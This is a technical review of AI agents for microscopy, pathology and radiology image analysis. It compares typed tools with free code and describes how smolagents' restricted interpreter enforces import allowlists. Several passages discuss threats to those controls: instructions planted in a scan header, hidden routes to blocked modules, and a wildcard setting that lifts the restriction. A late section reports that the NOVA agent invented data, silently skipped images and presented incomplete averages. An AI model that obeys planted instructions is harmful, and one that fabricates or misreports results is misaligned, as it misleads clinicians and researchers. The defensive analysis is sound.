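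The agent did better when it wasn't given a list of 98 functions from common image-processing libraries. Its MedSAM score rose from 0.971 to 1.037, and its other two scores rose slightly. With the list, the model used certain functions too often, such as one that deletes small objects. It already knew these libraries, so the descriptions added little. A laboratory's private tools are different, because the model can't have learned about them in training.

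The experiment also shows that a score from few images can be unreliable. Wang, Horstmann and colleagues added an automatic search for better settings, such as the threshold for detecting a spot. Halving the number of trials in this search lowered the validation score on Polaris from 0.733 to 0.718 but raised the test score from 0.877 to 0.910. The longer search had found settings that suited the particular validation images.

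Something similar may have happened to Moris and Orlando, who chose their models using only 31 validation images. Their score on PUMA tissue fell from 0.732 on the validation images to 0.691 on the test images, and their score on nuclei fell from 0.717 to 0.624.

### Agents without any score

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under conditions closer to those a biologist faces with a new experiment. The agents received raw microscope images and a request, but not the reference answers. They could write code, download packages and trained networks, and use ordinary imaging software. The 16 tasks came from published studies and included counting cells, tracking bacteria and measuring structures in 3D.

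When all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, three general coding agents averaged between 0.58 and 0.65, and three agents designed for biology averaged between 0.50 and 0.57. A general agent scored best or tied for best on 14 of the 16 tasks. This is evidence against building a special harness, but not against trained tools, since the general agents could download those too. Some of the biology agents were designed to work with a person, which the test didn't allow.

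The best agents did well on routine tasks with 2D images, scoring 0.85 to 0.96 on three of them. No agent scored above 0.10 on measuring small bright spots in 3D, even with stronger models.

The results were also unreliable. For 40% of the combinations of agent and task, the scores of identical runs differed by more than 0.2, and nothing about a run showed whether to trust it. Pan and colleagues had an expert cell biologist judge the methods, checks and reports of 20 runs, and the expert's marks had essentially no correlation with the accuracy of the results (−0.03). Five runs that scored below 0.1 for accuracy still earned between 0.74 and 0.82 for their process. Running time was also a poor guide, since the longest of three runs was the best in only 20 of 70 cases.

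An expert's written protocol didn't help on average either. With one of the cheaper models, it raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 but lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42. A laboratory would have needed a reference to know that it should keep the protocol for the first task and drop it for the second.

### When a tool library still matters

A tool library matters most when a laboratory has no labelled images. The agents of November 2026 learned each structure from examples, but a laboratory that wants nuclei counted on its slides may have no outlines to provide. A trained network such as HoVer-Net has already learned from images that other experts labelled. *GenCellAgent* (2025), an agent designed for this situation, chooses among existing networks for outlining cells. If none fits, it works from a text description of the target and refines the result.

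Tools are also valuable when the agent can't get a score for its work. A trained network can also be wrong on a new image, but its developers can measure its errors once on labelled data, so that every user knows roughly what to expect. A program the agent has just written hasn't been tested this way. If a laboratory can label even 25 to 100 images, it can score the library's tool and the agent's program on the same images and use the better one, as long as it keeps some of the images out of development.

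Limited computing power is another reason, especially for 3D scans. An agent with a CPU and eight hours couldn't train a network as good as nnU-Net's on these scans. If a library includes a network already trained for the same structure, the agent can run that network, which takes far less computation than training one.

Finally, some work requires a standard method. If a trial compares tumour volumes from several hospitals, they all need to define and measure the tumour in the same way, and separately written programs may not do that. A laboratory can also get consistent measurements from an agent's code by freezing one program, testing it and giving every site the same copy, but the program is then a tool itself.

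## Agents limited to fixed operations compared with agents that write any code

Instead of policing the code an agent writes, developers can stop it from writing any. The agent then works only through typed tools, whose arguments are fixed and checked by the harness, and it can't add operations of its own. The agent in *LesionAgent* works this way. So does the agent in *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), which operates two medical image viewers. One viewer has a built-in Python console, but the developers keep the agent from using it because arbitrary code would make the system easier to attack and harder to audit.

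It is harder to find out whether limiting agents to fixed operations makes them less accurate, because agents that write code and agents that don't usually differ in other ways too, such as their instructions and the neural networks they can call.

### How LesionAgent reads a series of scans

Doctors scan many cancer patients every few months to decide whether to continue a treatment. Clinical trials commonly judge the result by RECIST 1.1, a guideline for measuring how solid tumours respond. The person reading the scans chooses up to five target lesions on the first scan, with at most two in any organ, and adds up their diameters. A fall of at least 30% from this first sum is a partial response, and the disappearance of all lesions is a complete response. Progression is a rise of at least 20% and at least 5 mm from the smallest sum so far, a new lesion, or clear growth of the other lesions.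 Anything else is stable disease.

Suppose the diameters add up to 100 mm at the first scan, 60 mm at the second and 75 mm at the third. The second scan shows a partial response. The third shows progression because 75 mm is 25% above the smallest sum, even though the tumours are still smaller than at the start.

LesionAgent has 18 typed tools. Some run 3D neural networks that detect, outline and track lesions. Others render views of the scans, update the agent's records or send a question to a clinician. The agent has no shell, file access or code execution, so it can't change anything outside its reading of the scans.

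The records form a registry, a table with an entry for each lesion at each visit. Each entry holds either an outline or a status such as "absent" or "too small to measure". The registry is stored outside the language model, which matters because a typical read takes about 100 tool calls. A final report lists any lesion from the first scan that still lacks a status.

The model judges whether a spot is a lesion and whether it is new, but an ordinary program does all the measuring and applies RECIST. Some tools also enforce RECIST. For example, the tool that sets the target lesions rejects a choice of three liver lesions. Before the agent can record a new lesion, another tool shows it the same position on the first scan. If there is any reason for doubt, the agent must explain why it is certain.

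### The comparison with Claude Code

*LesionAgent* compares its system with Claude Code on HCUCH, a public dataset of 47 CT scans from 14 patients. Both ran on Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code could write any Python and use a shell, with no time limit. In one run it had only general scientific libraries, and in another it could also call LesionAgent's five 3D networks as Python functions. A third system chained the same networks by fixed rules, without a language model.

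The main measure of detection is F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported lesions that are real) with recall R (the share of real lesions that the agent reports):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a patient has 20 lesions and an agent reports 8, all of them real, the agent's precision is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.57.

In the table, tracking is the share of lesions the system found again at the next visit. Length error is the median error in the targets' long diameters. Response is the accuracy of the RECIST category, averaged over the categories, so a system that always answered "stable" would score 33%. The last three figures for Claude Code without the networks come from published differences and are approximate.

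| System | Detection F1 | Tracking | Length error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LesionAgent | 78% | 88% | 1.9 mm | 95% |
| LesionAgent without its written instructions | 68% | 80% | 2.6 mm | 95% |
| LesionAgent without views and checks | 76% | 86% | 2.5 mm | 91% |
| LesionAgent without the 3D networks | 36% | 61% | 2.0 mm | 61% |
| Claude Code with the 3D networks | 41% | 86% | 1.6 mm | 93% |
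| Claude Code without the 3D networks | 31% | 63% | 2.3 mm | 80% |
| Fixed rules with the 3D networks | 62% | 86% | 4.5 mm | 40% |

Using the same networks, Claude Code found far fewer lesions than LesionAgent but nearly matched it on everything else. The difference between their response scores is tiny. Only 23 follow-up scans have a reference response category, and 19 of these are stable, so one more mistake on a stable scan would lower the score by about two points.

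The fixed rules detected more lesions than Claude Code but did badly at assessing response. They count a finding as a new lesion if it measures at least 10 mm and lies at least 20 mm from every finding on the first scan, so they report progression when the detector misses such a lesion on the first scan and finds it later. Over 56 follow-ups from HCUCH and a second dataset, TumorMap, the rules reported false progression 33 times for this or a similar reason, while LesionAgent reported it twice. Both language-model agents did much better than the rules on HCUCH, so judgement seems to matter more for assessing response than the ability to write code.

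### Why the gap doesn't measure the restriction

*LesionAgent* reasonably attributes the 37-point gap in F1 to the harness. However, the harness adds instructions, memory and checks as well as preventing the agent from writing code, and any of these changes could explain the gap.

Part of the difference comes from how thorough each agent tried to be. LesionAgent's instructions tell it to accept or reject every candidate lesion, and the registry keeps each one open until it does. Claude Code had no such instruction. In a patient with many lung metastases, it noted them but measured only eight lesions, which was enough to determine the response to treatment.

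Without its written instructions, LesionAgent still scored 68%, 27 points more than Claude Code with the networks. But the scoring helped LesionAgent in this comparison, because candidates it left undecided counted as reported lesions, while Claude Code got credit only for the lesions in its answer.

The program that applies RECIST improves LesionAgent's accuracy, which fell from 95% to 79% when the language model chose the response category itself. But Claude Code's 93% also depends on this program, which took Claude Code's measurements as input. An agent that writes code can therefore also use a fixed program for its last step.

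Without the 3D networks, the two systems were much closer in detection, at 36% and 31%, and Claude Code did better on response. Adding the networks raised F1 by 42 points in LesionAgent and by 10 in Claude Code. The harness seems to have helped mainly by making the model use the networks thoroughly, and a developer could try to do the same for an agent that writes code.

The HCUCH results may also overstate LesionAgent's performance, because its developers used that dataset to write the instructions and run all the ablations (tests that remove one part at a time). On TumorMap, LesionAgent scored 62% for detection and Claude Code without the networks scored 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −12 to 28 percentage points. LesionAgent was compared with Claude Code using the same networks only on HCUCH.

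A fairer test would add a Python tool to LesionAgent and change nothing else. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) similarly compares three sets of tools on programming tasks, keeping the harness, models and prompts the same. But a programming agent has to write code with all three, so the experiment doesn't include an agent limited to fixed operations like LesionAgent.

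### Valid operations with the wrong settings

Typed tools stop an agent from inventing an operation, but the agent can still misuse a real one. In TIAgent, a pathology system that Rao and colleagues described in October 2026, a language model turns the user's request into a plan. The user can review and change the plan, and the model then matches each step to an approved operation. Ordinary software connects the operations into a graph, checks that they and their parameters fit together, and runs the result. In one example, the model turned a request for the density of immune cells in the tissue around a breast tumour into a six-step plan.

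The software can check that a parameter is allowed, but not that it matches what the user meant. If a user asks for a slide at one magnification and the plan specifies another, the graph may still run and return a number. Gemma3-12B could therefore choose the right operation much more often than the right parameters.

Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes could be harder to notice. All 90 of GLM-5.2's workflows ran and used the right operation, yet six had the wrong parameters.

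The wording of an argument can matter just as much. Isensee, Harsy and colleagues (2026), in *nnInteractive Agent*, tested VoxTell, the network that LesionAgent uses to detect lesions from a text description. It returned an empty mask for "the tumor of the right adrenal gland" but scored a Dice of 0.79 for "adrenal tumor" in the same scan.

LesionAgent guards against this by trying several descriptions and comparing each accepted outline with one from a second network. If the long diameters differ by more than 5 mm or 30%, whichever is larger, the agent looks at both outlines and picks one. Removing the views and checks cut the cost of a typical read from $2.70 to $0.80 but raised the length error from 1.9 to 2.5 mm.

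### Turning an agent's code into fixed steps

*Taurus* (Hu and Sharma, 2026) compared fixed operations with free code on CT scans of the aorta. The free-form agents wrote new segmentation code for each scan. They had no labelled examples to learn from, unlike the agents in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*. In the Taurus system, a program first labels the scan, then a language model looks at the result and corrects it with fixed commands, such as painting a region or adding a branch.

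In four of the six datasets, the first version of Taurus did worse on most cases than a free-form agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The free-form agent measured how bright the blood was in each scan before choosing a threshold, while Taurus used the same threshold for every scan. The agent also traced the bulge of an aneurysm out to the surrounding fat. Both steps can be done without a language model once someone has thought of them, so Hu and Sharma added them to the automated program. On 38 scans kept out of development, the program's median score rose from 0.321 to 0.620 without any review by a model.

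The final version also gives the model multiple-choice questions. It might show three possible outlines of an aneurysm and apply the one the model picks. This version scored a median of 0.805, against 0.802 for the free-form Opus agent, and cost $1.22 per scan instead of $2.71.

The final version of Taurus also lets the model write short programs, under checks, so its better result can't be credited to fixed operations alone. The previous version, in which the model wrote code only four times in 38 cases, scored 0.704. Hu and Sharma had studied the results on the 38 scans before they designed the final version. Taurus could also use trained networks to find the vessels, while the free-form agents had none, so free-form agents might have done better than Taurus with equal tools. The costs leave out the work of building Taurus.

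Fixed steps failed badly on scans that didn't suit them. On two scans without usable contrast, the automated program produced almost empty labels, and every version of Taurus scored below 0.04. A cheaper free-form agent, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the scans directly. Its median score on the four test scans from that dataset was 0.823, compared with 0.442 for the final version of Taurus.

In another dataset, 17 of 98 scans had headers that gave the wrong orientation, and the first version of Taurus placed the aorta on the spine. The reviewing model flagged all 17 scans but had no command to repair them. Hu and Sharma later added a command that rebuilds the main vessel from a chosen point.

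### What a fixed set of tools guarantees

These limits let a laboratory list everything the agent can do. LesionAgent can record a lesion that doesn't exist, but it can't overwrite a scan or send data to a web address of its choosing. This holds even if text planted in a scan misleads the model, because the harness still offers only 18 tools. With an agent that writes code, the laboratory has to consider everything Python can do on the computer where the code runs.

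The guarantee depends on the tools. A tool that saves a file wherever the model specifies would let an agent overwrite the originals by mistake. Tools from outside suppliers may also be malicious. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, lists such tools among the dangers of the shared protocols that connect models to outside software.

A log of fixed operations is also easier to read than saved code. Each entry in LesionAgent's log is a named operation with its arguments and result, and a clinician can look at the lesion in the viewing program. A laboratory can save the code an agent writes, but someone who knows Python then has to work out what each program did to the scan.

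Neither advantage ensures a correct reading. LesionAgent got the response wrong at 11 of the 56 follow-ups in HCUCH and TumorMap, and it missed five of the 11 cases of progression in TumorMap. In two of those five, it was waiting for a later scan to confirm a new lesion, but TumorMap has none. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a radiology viewer through 21 functions. According to *LesionAgent*, those agents found almost no new lesions in follow-up CT because they had trouble seeing the lesions, not using the tools.

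### Requests that nobody planned for

The main drawback of a fixed set of tools is that the agent can't do an analysis its developers didn't foresee. Isensee and colleagues designed their agent to handle unforeseen requests. It has 19 tools, most of them for viewing a scan or prompting nnInteractive, a network that turns a point, box or rough line into a 3D mask. One tool runs Python, which the agent can use to search the image, repeat an operation many times or draw its own figures.

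In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to segment and count the liver lesions in a CT scan. The agent outlined the liver, wrote code to find dark regions inside it, and drew a figure to compare them. It reported six definite lesions and one possible one, and said the sixth might be two lesions touching. When the user asked it to split the sixth lesion, the agent checked the boundary with more code and then split it.

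Another user asked for every rib as a separate object, named by side and number. The agent wrote its own bone-detection code to find candidate ribs, then sent nnInteractive 223 prompts. On its first pass it mistook both collarbones for first ribs and missed a rib under the shoulder blade, but it noticed and corrected these errors. A developer could build a tool for numbering ribs, but someone would first have to identify the need for it.

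These are selected examples, and the benchmark in the same study gives little evidence that code improves accuracy on ordinary requests. On 14 images with 51 named structures, Claude Code sent 14% to 17% of its prompts from its own code and Codex sent none, though these figures exclude code that an agent used only to examine the image. When given the location of each structure, both agents had a mean Dice of 0.85. Without it, Codex scored 0.84 and Claude Code 0.81, a difference that could be due to chance. Isensee and colleagues let users turn the Python tool off or limit it to calculations, but they didn't report results with it off.

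Typed tools suit a job like a RECIST reading, where a guideline defines the measurements and possible answers, and a hospital repeats the same steps for every patient. When such a job is new, free-form agents can help developers decide what to automate, as they did for Taurus. Research questions, such as NOVA's on survival and the shape of nuclei, are harder to plan for. To answer them, a laboratory has to let the agent write code and limit what that code can do.

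## How a restricted Python interpreter enforces import rules

NOVA runs its code in LocalPythonExecutor, the restricted interpreter that comes with smolagents. The interpreter is itself a Python program that runs other Python programs one instruction at a time, so it can block any instruction that breaks its rules. Ordinary Python lets a program import any installed module.

### From text to a syntax tree

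The interpreter first turns the model's code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's grammar. Each node in the tree is one element, such as a number, a name or a function call. For example, this line prints the average of a list of nuclear areas:

```python
print(statistics.mean(areas))
```

In simplified form, its tree looks like this:

```
call
├── function: print
└── argument: call
    ├── function: mean, from the module statistics
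    └── argument: areas
```

The interpreter then evaluates the nodes. It looks up the mean function and the list stored under the name "areas", calls the function on the list, and passes the result to print. Its developers must write a procedure for every kind of node, and it stops with an error if a program contains an operation they haven't defined, as Hugging Face explains in its security tutorial.

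Rules are easier to apply to the syntax tree than to the raw text. Every import statement produces an import node, so the interpreter can find all of them by looking for those nodes. A text search for "os" would also match "diagnosis".

### A program with one refused import

Suppose an agent has measured the average nuclear area in three images and wants to check that the folder contains exactly three files. It might write:

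```python
import statistics
areas = [41, 52, 48]
print(statistics.mean(areas))
import os
print(len(os.listdir("images")) == len(areas))
```

The statistics module is an authorised import, so the first line succeeds. The second line stores the list, and the third prints 47. On the fourth line, the interpreter reaches an import node for os, finds that os isn't authorised, and stops, so the last line never runs.

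The error message in Hugging Face's tutorial identifies the line that failed, gives the reason as "Import of os is not allowed", and lists the authorised modules. The harness passes this message to the model, which can then choose a different module. NOVA authorises pathlib, a module for working with files and folders, so a sensible second attempt would be:

```python
from pathlib import Path
files = list(Path("images").iterdir())
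print(len(files) == len(areas))
```

This program doesn't define "areas", but the interpreter still has the list from the first attempt, because it stored the list before the error. If the folder holds three files, the program prints True.

The interpreter checks an import only when it reaches that line, so earlier lines have already taken effect. If the third line overwrote a scan, blocking an import on the fourth would not restore it. A program with a syntax error can't cause this kind of damage, because the interpreter can't parse it into a tree and so runs none of it.

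### Built-in functions and hidden routes to modules

Python's built-in functions need no import. Many are harmless, such as len, which counts the items in a list, but open can read and write files. A restricted interpreter therefore has to control function calls as well as imports.

The Hugging Face forum thread *I’m trying to run this piece of code that i have found* quotes the smolagents code that checks function calls. When a program calls a function by name, the interpreter looks for that name among the program's variables, then in two collections of tools, and finally among a set of error types. If it doesn't find the name, it rejects the call, so a built-in function works only if someone has put it in one of these places. Developers can add their own functions through a setting.

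Many modules import os and keep a reference to it, so a program might reach os through an authorised module without importing it. The interpreter checks for this and refuses access. Later versions of smolagents also inspect the values that a program's steps produce, and block calls to the special methods that expose Python's internals. These checks have had flaws, including one from 2026 that NIST's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* attributes to an incomplete earlier fix.

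### Limits on steps and time

A program can obey every import rule and still run forever, so NOVA's interpreter stops after ten million operations. Hugging Face's tutorial describes a separate limit of one million iterations of a `while` loop.

Whether a program reaches the operation limit depends on how the model writes the code, as well as on how much work the computer does. For example, a loop that adds up the areas of 1,000 nuclei uses 5,000 operations if each pass takes five to look up the values, add them and store the total. A single call to a library function that sums the whole list uses only a few, because the interpreter doesn't count the steps inside the function. In NOVA's tests, some correct programs hit the limit.

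Vaidya and colleagues probably didn't choose the limit of ten million operations with pathology in mind, since the same figure appears in *python executor*, a file from another project that builds on the smolagents interpreter. According to a comment in that file, the interpreter allows up to ten million operations and one million while-loop passes, and has no time limit.

The last point is out of date. Hugging Face's reference page for version 1.26 gives a default time limit of 30 seconds, which developers can change or turn off. The page doesn't mention an operation limit, so developers would have to check the source code to see whether the limit of ten million operations still applies. The page also lists a default limit of 50,000 characters on printed output, so an agent that prints every nucleus on a large slide may not see the whole list.

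Unlike an operation limit, a time limit includes the time a program spends inside libraries and tools. This matters for NOVA, which spent about two hours on each SlideQA question. Each question allowed at most 20 rounds, so the average round lasted more than six minutes. Some of that time went on waiting for the model, but much of it was probably spent running code. Anyone who runs NOVA on a current version of smolagents would probably have to raise the 30-second limit.

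### The modules that NOVA authorises

Vaidya and colleagues authorise 38 modules. All the agents in their benchmark that could run code had the same list.

| Purpose | Authorised modules |
|---|---|
| General programming | collections, itertools, queue, datetime, time, math, statistics, random, re, unicodedata, stat, json |
| Files and saved data | pathlib, shutil, pickle, zarr, h5py |
| Numbers and tables | numpy, scipy, pandas, statsmodels |
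| Machine learning and survival analysis | sklearn, sksurv, lifelines, torch, torchvision |
| Images and slides | cv2, skimage, PIL, openslide |
| Networks, cells and spatial data | networkx, scanpy, geopandas, spatialdata, shapely |
| Charts and progress bars | matplotlib, seaborn, tqdm |

Eleven of these are the modules that smolagents authorises by default. The NOVA paper lists one of them, stat, under statistical utilities, but it interprets information about files, such as their type and permissions. The module is fairly harmless, but the mistake shows that a module's name can mislead developers about what it does.

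Vaidya and colleagues block os because it gives code unrestricted access to the file system. However, their list of allowed imports includes pathlib and shutil, which can also write, move and delete files, so the ban does little to keep the agent away from the user's files. It is more useful for blocking other features of os, such as running shell commands and reading environment variables.

### What happens if the prompt or the interpreter fails

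The interpreter blocks imports of os even if the model fails to follow the ban in NOVA's prompt, for example during a long task. The blocked import still uses up one of the agent's 20 rounds.

If the interpreter fails to block an import, perhaps because a developer authorised os by mistake, the prompt is the only protection left. A model that follows its instructions still won't import os, so the mistake could go unnoticed for months. But no instruction in the prompt can stop an infinite loop that the model wrote by accident.

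Banning imports in both the prompt and the interpreter is better than relying on one layer, but the two don't fail independently. Someone who plants instructions in a scan's header can tell the model to ignore the ban and also try to exploit a flaw in the interpreter. The interpreter then has to stop the attack on its own.

NOVA's code runs on the same computer as the harness, so if both layers fail, it can do whatever the user's account can do. Vaidya and colleagues used cloud machines for the benchmark, but a pathologist who installed NOVA on a hospital workstation with the same settings would be running the model's code on that workstation. For untrusted code, Hugging Face recommends a remote executor, which runs the code in a separate environment.

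### Tools don't follow the import list

The import list applies to the code the model writes, not to the tools it calls. Developers pass the tools to the interpreter as ordinary Python functions when they set up the agent. When the model's code calls NOVA's nuclei tool, the interpreter evaluates the arguments, such as an image path, and then calls the function, which runs in ordinary Python.

The import rules restrict the code the agent writes but not the code inside its tools. NOVA needs this exemption because its nuclei tool runs HoVer-Net, which isn't among the 38 authorised modules. The agent can use HoVer-Net through the tool but can't import it. A tool can also import os, so a developer could write one that lists the images in a single approved folder, which would give the agent the file names without letting it run shell commands.

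A tool is a good way to give an agent a limited version of a risky ability, but its developers are responsible for setting the limits. If a tool deletes any file whose path it receives, a ban on importing `os` won't protect the original scans.

The interpreter likewise checks the model's call to a function in an authorised library, such as numpy or torch, but not the steps inside that function. Developers who authorise a library therefore accept nearly everything its functions can do, except what the interpreter specifically blocks.

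### A stricter design for drug questions

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes an agent with much tighter rules. The agent, DrugClaw, answers questions about drugs, such as their side effects and approved uses. Its 57 active tools each retrieve records from a source such as the US regulator's drug labels.

For each part of a question, the model writes a short program that calls one tool. Wang, Li and colleagues chose this over fixed calls because a single rigid format would leave out filters that only some sources offer. They also considered it unsafe to let the agent run arbitrary Python, so they defined a small subset of the language for it to use.

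Before a program runs, DrugClaw builds its syntax tree and rejects the whole program if the tree contains any of nine kinds of node. These include while loops, class definitions and "with" blocks, which programmers often use to open files. DrugClaw also rejects any import other than json, math, re and statistics. These modules are enough to read structured data, do arithmetic, search text and calculate figures such as medians.

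If the program passes, it runs with only 24 built-in names, four of which are error types. It can use len, sum and print, for example, but not open. It can reach the tool only through a proxy, an object that passes on ordinary requests but blocks requests for the special attributes that lead into Python's internals. A timer stops the program if it takes too long.

| | NOVA | DrugClaw |
|---|---|---|
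| Authorised modules | 38 | 4 |
| When it checks imports | When it reaches each import | Before the program starts |
| While loops | Allowed, with a limit on passes | Rejected |
| Limit on running time | Ten million operations | A timer |
| Access to tools | Direct calls to functions | Calls through a proxy |
| After a refusal | The model reads the error and tries again | The system runs the tool's standard search |

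Under its strict rules, DrugClaw rejected fewer than 1% of the programs in the reported runs, and the timer stopped fewer than 0.5% of the tool calls. These programs only had to fetch and summarise records, though, and if one failed, the system could always run the tool's standard search instead. It logs such failures but doesn't tell the user, who may get the results of a broader search without knowing it.

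An imaging agent would have more trouble with these rules. It could still find the percentage of cancerous nuclei in each image of a folder if one tool listed the images, another classified the nuclei, and a third saved the answer. The model's own code would only have to count and divide. But that code couldn't open an image, import numpy, or fit the survival models that some of NOVA's questions require. Developers would have to supply a tool for each of these jobs, which brings back the main drawback of agents limited to fixed operations.

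### Checks before and during a run

DrugClaw would reject the five-line program about nuclear areas before running any of it, because of the import on line four. The program therefore couldn't leave behind a half-finished result or a changed file. The smolagents interpreter would run the first three lines before reaching the import.

However, checking a program's text can't reveal everything that will happen when it runs. DrugClaw allows "for" loops, and a loop over a trillion numbers has the same grammar as a loop over ten. The text may also not show which object a name will refer to when the program uses it. DrugClaw therefore needs the timer and the proxy as well as the check of the syntax tree.

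Checks during a run can examine the actual objects and count the steps executed, but they can't undo earlier steps. They work well with checks made before a run, and smolagents could in principle do more of those. The syntax tree already contains every import statement, so a developer could compare them all with the list of allowed imports before the interpreter evaluates the first line.

### Allowlists and blocklists

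NOVA's interpreter uses an allowlist, so a program can import only the 38 modules on it. The interpreter refuses os because os isn't one of them. The sentence in NOVA's prompt that bans os works like a blocklist, which permits everything except the listed items.

The difference between an allowlist and a blocklist matters most for modules the developers didn't consider. NOVA's interpreter also blocks socket, which opens network connections, although the paper never mentions it. It blocks csv too, a harmless module for reading simple tables, so the model has to use pandas or another alternative. A blocklist containing only os would allow both imports. An omission from an allowlist stops some legitimate work, but the error message makes the problem obvious, whereas an omission from a blocklist allows a dangerous import, possibly without an error to reveal it.

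Both systems combine allowlists with blocklists. DrugClaw uses allowlists for modules and built-in functions, and blocklists for syntax and special attributes. The smolagents interpreter uses an allowlist for imports, but also checks for specific dangerous modules and functions that a program might reach in other ways. The blocklists are probably the weaker part of both designs, because developers have to anticipate every dangerous case.

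In smolagents, developers can also put an asterisk in the list of authorised imports, which allows every module and so removes the restriction. One user in the forum thread suggests this setting to get around an error but isn't sure it will work.

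## How limits on code change the agent's analysis

Vaidya and colleagues reviewed every SlideQuest question on which NOVA scored zero in all three runs. They sorted the causes into four groups: faulty tools, framework limits, tools or data that the agent ignored, and made-up results. The most common framework problem was the operation limit, a cap of ten million steps meant to stop infinite loops. It also stopped correct programs, mostly on questions about nuclei and small image regions. The agent then often retried with only part of the data and gave an incomplete or wrong answer.

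The review doesn't give the number of questions in each group, but the failure rates set a maximum. NOVA scored zero in 24 of 75 attempts at CellularQA questions and 31 of 75 at PatchQA questions. A question entered the review only if all three attempts scored zero, so at most eight CellularQA questions and ten PatchQA questions could qualify. The operation limit explains only some of these, since faulty tools also caused failures in both categories. However, the review leaves out questions where the limit spoiled only one of the three runs, or where an incomplete answer earned partial credit.

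### How a harmless loop uses ten million operations

Suppose the agent wants to count the dark pixels in a greyscale image that is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high. It might write:

```python
count = 0
for y in range(1000):
    for x in range(1000):
        if image[y, x] < 100:
            count += 1
```

If every node in the syntax tree counts as one operation, the fourth line uses eight per pixel: the `if` statement, the comparison, the image lookup, the image name, the coordinate pair, y, x, and the number 100. The last line adds a few more when the pixel is dark. At an estimated ten operations per pixel, the loop uses the whole budget of about 10⁶ × 10 = 10⁷ operations on one fairly small image.

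The agent could get the same count from a single line:

```python
count = (image < 100).sum()
```

This line uses fewer than ten operations however large the image is, because the looping happens inside numpy.

| Image size in pixels | Operations for the loop | Operations for numpy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 200 | 400,000 | Fewer than 10 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 10 million | Fewer than 10 |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 1 billion | Fewer than 10 |

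Code that answers questions about nuclei can also exceed the operation limit, even without looping over pixels. Six of the CellularQA questions require distances. If an image has 500 nuclei and the agent's code compares each one with every other, it makes about 250,000 comparisons. If each comparison takes ten operations, that comes to 2.5 million operations per image, so a folder of five such images would exceed the limit. The agent would see no error when it tried the code on one image, only when it ran the whole folder.

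The operation limit also misses some heavy computation, because one call to a library function could train a neural network for days and count as only a handful of operations. A time limit is better at catching this, but whether a program finishes within it depends on the speed of the computer and what else is running on it. An operation limit stops the same program at the same point on any computer, provided the data and random seeds are the same, which makes the failure easier to reproduce and repair.

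NOVA's added instructions don't mention the operation limit, so the model isn't told that a slow loop will fail. A model that always followed their advice to use existing image-processing libraries would rarely hit the limit. It would be easy to test adding a sentence that explains that loops over pixels count towards the limit, while work inside numpy doesn't.

### Answers from part of the data

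An agent that hits the limit can replace the loop with a library call, which is better than dropping some of the images. If the count restarts with each new piece of code, the agent can also process a few images per round and keep the results in the interpreter's memory, although it has only 20 rounds.

Dropping images can change the answer a lot. In the earlier four-image example, the percentages of cancerous nuclei were 55, 80, 20 and 4, which average 39.75. An agent that processed only the first two images would report 67.5, about 70% too high.

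If the images in a folder are similar, an agent might well average only half of them and still be within SlideQuest's 15% tolerance, which earns full marks. Because 23 of the 25 CellularQA questions involve summary statistics, some incomplete analyses may have been scored as correct. A user who sees only the average can't tell how many images went into it.

The harness could catch much of this with an ordinary program that compares the images in the folder with those in the results and gives the model a list of any that are missing. LesionAgent's registry does something similar for tumours. Such a check wouldn't catch an agent that shrank every image or measured only one corner of each, so the harness would also need to record the area analysed.

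### A shared limit with unequal effects

All the set-ups that could run code had the same interpreter, modules and operation limit, but the limit was probably harder on the agents without tools. NOVA's tools run in ordinary Python, so the interpreter doesn't count the steps inside them. When an agent has to find and measure nuclei with its own code, every step of every loop counts towards the limit.

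Some of the 0.151 that the tools added to NOVA's score may therefore come from the limit. The effect would be largest in CellularQA and PatchQA, where the reviewers saw the limit stop correct code. The limit would matter less in DataQA, which gained the most from the tools.

Vaidya and colleagues found that even the agent with all the tools sometimes rewrote functions it already had, such as the one that computes the area inside an outline. This was often harmless, but the rewritten code counted towards the limit, while steps inside a tool didn't. Ignoring a tool and hitting the limit are separate groups in the review, but the first could lead to the second.

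### Failures that the limits don't explain

On the convexity question, the agent recalculated a value that the tissue tool had already supplied. The limits clearly did not cause this failure, since the agent's code made three tool calls and one division, far below any limit.

Other failures began with the tools' output, as in the case of the metaplastic tumour that a scoring function misjudged. Sometimes the tool and the question used different names for the same classes, and the agent left out relevant classes or made up irrelevant ones. For example, the nuclei tool has separate labels for neoplastic cells and non-neoplastic epithelial cells. In NOVA's case study, it labelled 180 nuclei from the Luminal B tumour as neoplastic and none as non-neoplastic epithelial. Breast cancers like this one grow from epithelial cells, so if a question asked for epithelial nuclei, code that looked for the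 word "epithelial" would report 0 instead of 180.

The agent also overused Python's try/except blocks, which let a program respond to an error and carry on instead of stopping. They are useful when one damaged file shouldn't ruin a long analysis, but NOVA's code sometimes skipped data that it could have recovered. If seven of ten images load and the program silently skips the rest, it prints an average that looks complete, and the model gets no error message to learn from. An import that fails inside such a block could go unnoticed in the same way.

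In the worst cases, the agent invented data because it couldn't load the real inputs, or used a crude rule such as "darker nuclei are cancerous" instead of the nuclei tool. The crude rule looks like the model's own choice, since the tool was available. The review doesn't identify why the inputs failed to load. The import list may have blocked a library needed to read a file, or the path may have been wrong or the file damaged.

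A limit can stop an analysis, but it doesn't force the agent to invent a result or hide the fact that images are missing. The agent could have saved a partial answer with a note that it covered only 12 of 40 images. SlideQuest gives no credit for such a note, so its scoring favours a guess over an honest failure, while a hospital would prefer the honest failure.

### Misused tools where nothing stopped the code

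Research on ordinary photographs suggests that agents misuse working tools even when no limits restrict them. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two open models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in high-resolution images. Both models can crop an image to look at part of it more closely. For each correct answer, the researchers gave the crops to GPT-4o and asked whether the object in the question was visible.

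At least one crop showed the object in 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. In the rest, every crop missed the object and the model still answered correctly, perhaps by guessing from the answer options. The test was lenient, because it required only one crop to show the object, however many others missed it.
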